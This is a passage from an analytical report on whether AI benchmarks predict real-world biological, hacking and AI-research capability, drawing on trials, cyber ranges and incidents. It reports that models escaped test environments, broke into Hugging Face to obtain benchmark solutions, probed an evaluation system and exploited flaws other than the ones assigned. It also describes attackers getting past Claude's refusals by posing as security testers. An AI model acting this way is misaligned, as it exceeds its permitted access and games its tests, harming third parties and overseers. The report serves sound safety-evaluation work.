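From pilot work, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that gap. The actual success rates were much lower, which made the trial much less sensitive. They calculated that if models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only 36% of the time. If models had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would still have missed the difference about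 a quarter of the time.

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect. A standard 95% confidence interval for 4 successes in 77 is about 2% to 13%, far below the 40% that the planners had assumed. But the trial cannot rule out that models double the number of novices who can do this work, which a developer could reasonably regard as dangerous.

The trial was also easier than the real activity in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a single project. Completing the tasks would therefore not show that someone could make a dangerous virus. But participants had only eight weeks, could work only during the sessions, and could not ask another person for help. A determined attacker might take longer and have accomplices.

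### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues give these median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

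| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast of the success rate for the group with models was about five times the actual rate. Superforecasters came closest, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. The virologists' main error was to overestimate how many novices would succeed without AI. They expected models to raise the success rate by only a third, a smaller proportional increase than the superforecasters predicted. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn. With only 17 virologists, though, the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

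These errors are a reason to be careful with expert judgement about what a test result means in practice. The forecasters knew that models were good at biology questions, but few predicted that access to models would make so little difference to the main measure.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters answered again, and their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It rose to 0.7% when they were asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. They evidently thought that success in the laboratory would help predict actual harm. That is plausible, but it is a judgement by people who had mostly been wrong about the trial itself.

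### Hands-on skill, poor use or wrong advice

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Biologists call this tacit knowledge, and traditionally learn it by working beside someone who has it. A model could score very well on written questions without being able to teach it. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This fits the explanation, because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe.

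A shortage of hands-on skill cannot fully explain why participants failed. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge, yet 55% of the people without AI succeeded at it. Participants did far worse at molecular cloning, part of which is choosing the right pieces of DNA on a computer.

Participants may also have used the models badly. They took a four-hour course on using AI before the trial, but some hardly used the models during it, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that novices often did worse than the models alone, which suggests the same problem. As the trial went on, participants with models became less confident that the models were helping, while those without them became more confident that models would have helped.

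Hong and colleagues found no significant relationship between success at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check, and how much people used the models or how many images they uploaded. This does little to rule out poor use as the main obstacle. The estimate for overall use was so imprecise that there could still be a real relationship, and the amount of use is a poor measure of its quality. A person may write many messages because he is stuck. A test of abstract reasoning with no biology in it did predict success at cell culture. A score one standard deviation higher went with nearly double the odds of success. The movement task in the medication study also predicted practical success without resembling the work.

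The remaining explanation is that the models gave wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had already noticed models recommending incorrect DNA sequences and materials during molecular cloning. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, and the research institute RAND examined this more closely in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026). They compared participants' conversations with the models to the participants' laboratory notebooks.

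In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people with models asked for materials for the cloning task, and 56 appeared to have asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. On those figures, about four in five of the people who appeared to know what to use failed to complete it, which looks like strong evidence that a lack of hands-on skill was the obstacle.

The notebooks, however, showed that many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and four more chose the right pieces but the wrong method for joining them. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41%, about twice what the original figures implied.

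Rodriguez and colleagues caution that nobody can know how the other 31 would have done with the right plan, since they might have been less able in general and failed anyway. If all 60 had begun with a correct plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the group with models, compared with the actual 16%. The main result would have changed less, because those people would still have had to produce the virus.

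These figures show that many participants went wrong before hands-on skill could matter, at a step where a good enough model could have given them the answer. This seems to be the most important of the three explanations for the molecular cloning result, but it applies much less to virus production, where the success rate was also low. The figures cover only people who had models, so they don't show that the models misled people more often than an ordinary web search would have.

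Active Site's study also suggests a weakness in the written tests. Active Site chose its models partly because they did well on existing tests, including one on cloning, yet many people using them could not get a sound plan for the cloning task. A more demanding test on a computer might have exposed the problem without a laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked models to find pieces of DNA and put them together into a complete design. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that models were getting better at retrieving the pieces but still struggled to design the whole, which was close to what Active Site's participants needed help with.

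The three explanations lead to different expectations. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, better answers to written questions will do little to help novices. If people use models badly, they should benefit more as they gain practice, even if the models stay the same. If wrong advice is to blame, each more accurate model could help novices more, and the low success rates of 2025 would quickly become outdated.

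### Other trials of people with models

A smaller laboratory trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave a slightly more favourable result for AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day task involving bacteria. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet. Three of the five with the model completed the task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. With groups this small, a gap at least this large in the model's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time if the model made no difference.

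The second attempt is harder to interpret. One more person in each group succeeded, which would bring the totals to four and two, but Romero-Severson and colleagues report three for the group without the model. Experts had also helped participants who got stuck, which could have hidden or exaggerated the model's effect.

The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the trial. In early trials, they used a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and audio, thinking that novices would prefer it to text. People found it distracting, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to avoid that problem, but its long answers slowed people down. Someone who knew the equipment would have dismissed the instruction about the red button within seconds, but a novice had no reason to doubt it and might ruin the experiment trying to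 follow it. The effects of bad advice are therefore hard to separate from those of inexperience.

AISI has run its own laboratory studies and reports that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, unlike in the Active Site trial. But in its public account, AISI gives neither the success rates nor the results of a comparison group. These omissions matter because 55% of Active Site's participants without models succeeded at cell culture, a task the researchers had expected to be hard. AISI's result shows that novices with a model can do some difficult laboratory work, but it doesn't show how much of their success was due to the model.

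AISI's figures for written work are clearer. Non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology experiment compared with those who had only the internet, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. This is similar to Zhang and colleagues' result, which also concerns work on a computer. AISI also tried some AI-written plans in a real laboratory to check whether its graders' marks reflected whether the plans could work. That check is useful, but it doesn't show that the non-experts could have carried out the plans themselves.

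Models can also improve the plans of people who are already trained. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans. Those with AI scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a statistically significant difference. The judges considered none of the plans fully viable. Experts should be better than novices at spotting a model's errors, and they have more of the hands-on skill needed to use its good advice. A small improvement in an expert's plan might therefore matter more in practice than a large one in a novice's. But the trial measured only plans, so it does not show how much the experts' laboratory work would have improved.

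Small trials of this kind contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company had found notable uplift when novices used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. In the summer of 2025, Active Site's participants used Opus 4 and other models, and they completed the core tasks no more often than people without AI.

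At most, the Active Site result makes it less likely that the models of mid-2025 gave novices a dramatic advantage in laboratory work. It does not show that Anthropic raised a false alarm. The trial tested only part of the work that Anthropic's threshold covers, and it supplied the materials. Anthropic's participants wrote plans, and a model can improve a plan without making its author better at laboratory work. The Active Site trial also might have missed a doubling, so it could not have ruled out the danger.

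### What newer models change

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that 2025 models made in the trial, and that they handle badly written prompts much better. Novices should therefore get less wrong advice and need less skill to get a sound answer. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. That seems right for molecular cloning, where many people started with a plan that could not work. But this conclusion is inferred from the models' written answers, and only a trial with people can show how much more they would achieve with the newer models.

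Better models still make poor decisions in some laboratory settings. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave leading models the records from 20 points in real drug discovery and genomics projects and asked what the laboratory should do next. (This test is separate from the similarly named LAB-Bench.) GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the marking criteria. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, they showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An expert might supply that hint without noticing, but a novice probably could not.

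That result also calls for some caution. None of the tasks came from virology, each model attempted each task only once, and the marking followed the laboratory's actual decisions, so a model could lose marks for a different but sensible choice. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that models that have stopped making one set of errors will reliably guide a novice through a whole project.

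The Active Site trial compared people with and without access to a single generation of models. Those models scored well on written tests but did not produce the large gain in laboratory success that forecasters expected. Because the trial covered only one generation, it could not show whether models with higher scores help people more, which we would need to know to judge how well the tests predict laboratory success. A repeat with newer models would begin to answer that question, but the first trial cost $1.9 million and, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took a team of four more than a year.

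Active Site has said it intends to repeat the work. After learning the 2025 results, the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey predicted that 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. The forecasters made these predictions before SecureBio and RAND found how many participants had started the cloning work with the wrong materials or method. If newer models reliably correct that mistake, 7% is probably too low.

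## Hacking: from benchmarks and simulated networks to live systems

Hacking tests take place on computers, as real hacking does, while a written virology test leaves out the laboratory. A tester can give a model software that companies use and see whether the model can break in. The tests are also quick enough to repeat for each new model, whereas the Active Site trial took more than a year.

Most hacking tests leave out defenders. Companies have staff and software that watch for intruders, and an attacker who sets off an alarm may lose access before reaching anything valuable. A model under test can usually fail repeatedly without anyone reacting.

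### Isolated puzzles

The simplest practical tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, a format taken from human hacking competitions. The tester hides a string of text, the flag, in a small system with a weakness, and the model proves it has broken in by reporting the string. Cybench, a widely used set, has 40 of these puzzles.

AISI has its own collection of tasks, which covers skills such as attacking websites and working out what a program does without seeing its source code. It measured or estimated how long each task would take an expert, up to 12 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did nearly as well. AISI limits the computing budget on these tasks because models otherwise succeed too often for it to estimate the longest task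 they can manage.

The puzzles leave out most of an attack. The model knows that a weakness exists and has only a small system to search. It doesn't have to choose a target, move from one machine to another or avoid disturbing real users. High scores show that the models have many of the skills an attacker needs. But now that the leading models solve nearly all the puzzles, the scores can't show whether the next model is more dangerous than the last. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, relays a security firm co-founder's claim that the firm's AI agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks.

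### Turning real flaws into attacks

When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, it knew of no public benchmark hard enough to measure how well the model could write exploits. An exploit is a program or input that uses a software flaw to do something the software should prevent. An attacker needs to find a flaw and then exploit it, and these are different skills.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) soon provided a harder test with *ExploitGym*, a set of 898 tasks built from real flaws. The tasks target ordinary programs (520), the part of Chrome and related browsers that runs code from web pages (185), and the core of the Linux operating system (193). The model receives the program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to write an exploit that runs code it has no permission to run, and to use the exploit to fetch a flag from the target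 machine. Other AI models check that the exploit used the intended flaw.

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues switched off both the models' safeguards and some standard defences, such as one that shuffles a program's layout in memory so that an attacker cannot predict it. They then turned the defences back on and had each model retry the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Flaws exploited, defences off | Flaws exploited, defences on |
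|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview scores 17% without the defences and 5% with them. Most real software has some protection of this kind, so 5% is probably the better guide to a single attempt on a real system. Five of the seven models had a few successes without the defences and almost none with them.

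Even the 17% is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws can be exploited. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Wang and colleagues privately estimated that 60 to 70% of them can be. On that estimate, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws.

The scores also depend on more than skill. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often decided early that a flaw was unusable and stopped. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's normal safeguards, these blocked GPT-5.5's exploit attempts, usually before the model had used a single tool. The table is therefore weak evidence of what a member of the public could do with GPT-5.5 without getting round the safeguards.

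*ExploitGym* is far more realistic than a puzzle because it uses real flaws in real programs. But the model doesn't have to find the flaw, and it can have the target reset whenever an attempt goes wrong. On a live server, a failed attempt might crash the program and alert its owner.

Scores have risen quickly since. OpenAI reported 48.5% on ExploitGym for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model with restricted access, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). If about 65% of the flaws are exploitable, that is about three quarters of the possible total, though OpenAI's settings may have differed from those of Wang and colleagues. GPT-6 Astra has reached 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 browser flaws tested with the standard defences on, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

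### AISI's simulated networks

An exploit is only one step in breaking into an organisation. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must work out the rest of the attack itself.

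In tests AISI reported in May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview took over this network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Neither range had active defenders or defensive software, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alert. AISI had also planted the weaknesses, so each range had a route to the end, whereas real attackers may spend days on a network that has no usable route. AISI said at the time that its results did not show how well the models would do against defended systems in the real world.

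AISI has since removed one of these advantages. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range, built in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that has stronger security controls and no planned way in. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newest model succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes for about $50 of computing. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

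GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy is probably above 78%, because a model with that rate would succeed in all twelve attempts only about 5% of the time. All twelve attempts were on the same network, so they show that the model is reliable there but are much weaker evidence of how many other networks it could break into. Zero Energy also had no security team watching, and Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards.

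Some researchers have begun to add defences to their simulations. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) put protective software on individual machines in an open set of simulated networks, and found that leading models could alter their attack code to get past it. But such software follows set rules, so it can't change its response the way a security team can after noticing an intruder.

The security company Irregular makes its FrontierCyber test less artificial in another way, by testing models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates.

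| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Success on this test can mean discovering something about a real product, so the test comes close to measuring a criterion directly. The scores don't fall steadily as the tasks get harder. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. This could be chance, or models may find different tasks difficult than people do. If so, it would be risky to assume that a model that fails at one level will also fail at higher levels.

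### Ten professionals and a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison between a hacking benchmark and results on a live network. In a penetration test, an organisation invites people to break into its systems so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. Lin and colleagues hired ten professionals to test a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines, and gave AI agents the same job.

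Lin and colleagues also built an agent, ARTEMIS. Like other agents, it combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and organises its work. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other models that work in parallel, and a separate part checks each finding before submitting it. They judged the professionals and the agents by the severity and technical difficulty of the flaws they found, counting only ARTEMIS's first ten hours of work because the professionals had about ten hours each.

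A version of ARTEMIS that combined several models came second overall with 95.2 points. The best professional scored 111.4 and the weakest 25.4. That version found nine real flaws, while two professionals found 13 each. A second version, which used only GPT-5, scored 53.2 and beat half the professionals. It cost about $18 an hour to run, but only 55% of its reports were correct.

The results are most useful for the question of prediction when set beside the same agents' scores on Cybench.

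| Scaffold and model | Cybench puzzles solved | Points on the live network |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 |

With GPT-5, ARTEMIS did barely better than the simpler CyAgent scaffold on the puzzles but scored nearly three times as many points on the network. Lin and colleagues explain that ARTEMIS helps a model plan and keep track of a long job, which a small puzzle hardly requires, but doesn't add to the model's knowledge of hacking. Among models run in CyAgent, the one with the better puzzle score did slightly worse on the network.

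Three agents with one run each are too few to establish how well Cybench predicts field results. Lin and colleagues say their samples were too small for proper statistical tests. They also designed both ARTEMIS and the scoring system. But the large gap between the two GPT-5 agents suggests that a developer who tested the model only on puzzles could have badly underestimated what it could do with better software around it.

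Claude Code and another scaffold found nothing because they refused the task, not because they lacked skill. ARTEMIS ran on the same underlying models without any refusals.

Some results depended on which systems were on the network. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that required clicking through a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS missed because it worked through text commands. But ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers refused to load its page. ARTEMIS would have compared better with the professionals on a network with more old servers and fewer graphical interfaces.

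Lin and colleagues chose four flaws that ARTEMIS had missed and gave it hints, and it then found all four. Its main weakness therefore seems to have been noticing where to look rather than carrying out the attack. *ExploitGym* shows the model where to look, so its results would not have revealed that weakness.

Nobody tried to stop the agents in this live test either. The university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. This makes the study more like AISI's ranges than it might seem, although it used a real network.

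### An espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers got past Claude's refusals by pretending to do legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions.

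The group succeeded in only a few cases. Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. ARTEMIS also made false reports, so at least this weakness appeared in both a controlled study and a real attack.

Lin and colleagues think this kind of misuse shows that the benchmarks are flawed, because criminals and spies were already using leading models successfully when those models scored about 50% or less on the hacking benchmarks of the time. A model that fails at most tasks can still be very useful to attackers, though, because they can try many organisations and keep whatever succeeds, while a benchmark score is an average over tasks that the tester chose. In the espionage campaign, people also chose the targets and made some of the decisions.

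The campaign therefore confirms that 2025 models could help skilled attackers against real defences. It doesn't show how much the models helped, because nobody knows how many organisations the same group would have broken into without Claude.

### New flaws in widely used software

Finding unknown flaws in popular software is a more convenient measure of real-world ability, because researchers can check whether each flaw is real and can let a model search a copy of the code without attacking anybody. *CyberGym* (2025) combined a benchmark with a search of this kind. In the benchmark, agents try to reproduce 1,507 past flaws, each from a description, and GPT-5 reproduced 22% of them with extended reasoning turned on. Agents then searched 431 open-source projects and found 25 flaws that nobody had reported.

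That is a good sign for the benchmark, since agents with a fairly low score could do related real-world work. But to show that the score predicts discoveries, the researchers would have had to compare many models and find that higher-scoring ones discovered more flaws on the same budget.

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, with up to $100 million in credits, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. The model and the large increase in spending on finding flaws probably both contributed to the rise. Epoch AI points to evidence that older and smaller models could have found some of the same flaws.

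In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the AI tools he had used before, which had probably already found most of the flaws there were to find. The same model could therefore find many flaws in one program and almost none in another, depending on how thoroughly people had already searched.

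Newer models are still finding flaws in major software. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber found 81 severe flaws in the Firefox browser, according to Radar Digital. Benchmark scores and discoveries of flaws have risen together, but this is weak evidence that any particular benchmark predicts real-world hacking ability, since newer models do better at nearly everything.

Searching code also avoids the risk of detection. When AISI had models probe its own cloud systems, the models found real configuration mistakes, but AISI's monitoring also flagged their repeated suspicious attempts. An attacker might have been caught at that point.

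### The Hugging Face break-in

In an accident in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and was not expecting an attack. The models were taking the hacking benchmark *ExploitGym* and were looking for its solutions. To measure the most they could do, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks and was running them without its usual filters (OpenAI, 2026).

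Unlike the university in the ARTEMIS study, Hugging Face had not agreed to be attacked, and its defenders were free to respond. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that they detected and contained the intrusion before they knew who was behind it, but the models had still got into the company's systems and obtained test solutions. The incident answers part of the question AISI had left open in May by showing that these models could break into a real, defended company, though not without being detected.

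OpenAI drew a similar conclusion. It wrote that models had carried out long and complex attacks in AISI's tests, and that the incident implied "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings".

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the models' ability to do this should have surprised nobody. Epoch AI conceded that the details would have been hard to predict, but said that expert assessments and several independent benchmarks had already led it to expect that leading models without safeguards could carry out this kind of attack. The benchmarks had shown models doing what an attack like the one on Hugging Face requires: finding new flaws in real code, turning flaws into working exploits, and combining many steps to take over realistic networks.

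### Did anyone expect it beforehand?

Epoch AI published its analysis of Mythos Preview on 11 June, about six weeks before its post on the incident, which is good evidence that it did not identify the warning signs only in hindsight. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It also warned that if such capabilities became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

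The June analysis was right to warn about capability, but it mainly concerned an Anthropic model and did not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models in the incident. It also did not estimate the probability that a model could break into a company with working defences. Its index ranks models against one another, so knowing that a model is seven months ahead of a trend doesn't tell us how likely it is to break into a particular network. AISI, which had run some of the most realistic tests, had said in May that it did not know how its results would carry over to live systems.

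It is also hard to count the incident as a successful prediction. In June, Epoch AI had answered sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5's release had brought no catastrophe, even though the model matched Mythos Preview on many benchmarks. An absence of harm doesn't show that models are incapable, so although an incident could confirm Epoch AI's view, a July without incidents would not have counted against it.

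The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study of the Active Site trial made numerical predictions in advance, and most of them were wrong. Epoch AI's post, by contrast, cites no such forecast about a break-in.

### Which scores count as a warning?

Epoch AI named five sources of benchmark evidence in its post on the incident. The results from those sources were mixed for the leading models around that time.

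| Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|
| AISI's ranges | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol consistently took over a simulated company network |
| ExploitBench | Mythos wrote one exploit that was more reliable than the best human attempts |
| *ExploitGym* | Mythos Preview exploited 17% of flaws, or 5% with defences on |
| CyScenarioBench (complete simulated attacks) | Mythos 5 succeeded in 37% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 27% |
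| FrontierCyber | GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 to 17% of tasks below the Elite level, and none at that level |

A reader who looked only at AISI's ranges would have expected a break-in to succeed, but one who looked only at FrontierCyber, which uses real targets, might have expected it to fail. Zero Energy came later, but it would also have led readers to wrongly expect failure, since GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The June index used nearly every benchmark with suitable public scores, which partly addresses the concern that Epoch AI picked convenient examples. It doesn't settle which scores a reader should have trusted when they conflicted.

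A model that usually fails can still be likely to succeed at least once if it makes many attempts. With a 15% chance of success on each of ten independent attempts, it would succeed at least once about 80% of the time. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the true figure could be much lower. Even so, the evidence available in July supported Epoch AI's conclusion that the models *could* break into a company, which requires far less than a high average score.

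The incident is a poor test of any individual score, though. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release, while the benchmark results Epoch AI cited came from other models. If those models could already carry out difficult attacks, it was reasonable to expect at least as much from a stronger one, but the prototype's break-in can't show how well GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 14% predicts real-world capability.

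Researchers also can't estimate a success rate from a single success, because they would need to know how often models had seriously tried to break into live systems and failed. The ARTEMIS study recorded such failures, but people mostly hear about accidents like this one because the models got in.

### Predicting that a model would try

Epoch AI limited its argument to capability and treated the models' decision to attack another company as a separate, very important part of the incident. That decision is a matter of propensity, and a developer can learn almost nothing about propensity from a capability score.

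Models' earlier behavior was better evidence. Kahn and Forlini report that the same unreleased model had escaped from its test environments at other times, though without breaking into another company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several such warning signs and failed to act on them. According to Epoch AI, AISI had also described a model that was accidentally given an impossible hacking task and then tried to get into the evaluation system.

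The published *ExploitGym* results contained a faint hint of this. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 90 of them by using a different flaw from the one it had been told to exploit. Mythos Preview did the same for 69 of its 226 flags. The models may have just found an easier solution, and exploiting an unintended flaw in a test is very different from attacking an outside company. *ExploitGym* excluded these cases from its main score, which was necessary to measure one skill consistently. But a reader who looked only at that score would have missed how often the models departed from the assigned task.

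This evidence gave more reason to expect that a model without safeguards would go beyond the limits of a test if given a hard task and a large computing budget. It wasn't enough to predict the break-in at Hugging Face specifically, but OpenAI could still have responded to it by isolating and monitoring its tests better.

Other organisations, including AISI, which had its own incident while running models on its ranges, have since reconsidered how their models might behave during tests. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, even though the models' high hacking scores were already well known.

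## Software and AI research: from task scores to faster work

Estimates of how much AI speeds up software and research work still differ widely, even though AI research should be the easiest dangerous capability to check against real results. Companies that build AI models use them for this work every day and can count the failures as well as the successes, whereas outsiders hear about hacking mostly when an attack succeeds.

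Developers treat the automation of AI research as dangerous because models that speed up research lead to better models sooner, and those could speed up research further. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate would take months. Everyone else would then have much less time to prepare for each new capability, including the ability to make weapons or break into networks.

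Anthropic's current policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when overall progress in capabilities is, or is about to become, twice as fast as the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Because the threshold is defined by the real-world pace of progress, a test of software skills matters only if it helps predict that pace.

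### How a time horizon works

The best-known test in this area, from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), measures a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the time people need for each task. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

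Each model then attempts each task six times, with tools, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the success rate *p* on a task that takes people time *t*:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

The horizon *h* is the task length *t* at which *p* is 1/2, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model with a four-hour horizon and a *b* of 1 would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be one hour.

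A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people, so the figure doesn't mean that the model can work alone for four hours. The model's chance of success also varies from one four-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

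### How long the horizons are now

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that horizons doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, but with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few very long tasks and the model had solved most of the suite. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

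METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses scores on other benchmarks to estimate an 80% horizon of about 27 hours for the best models of September 2026.

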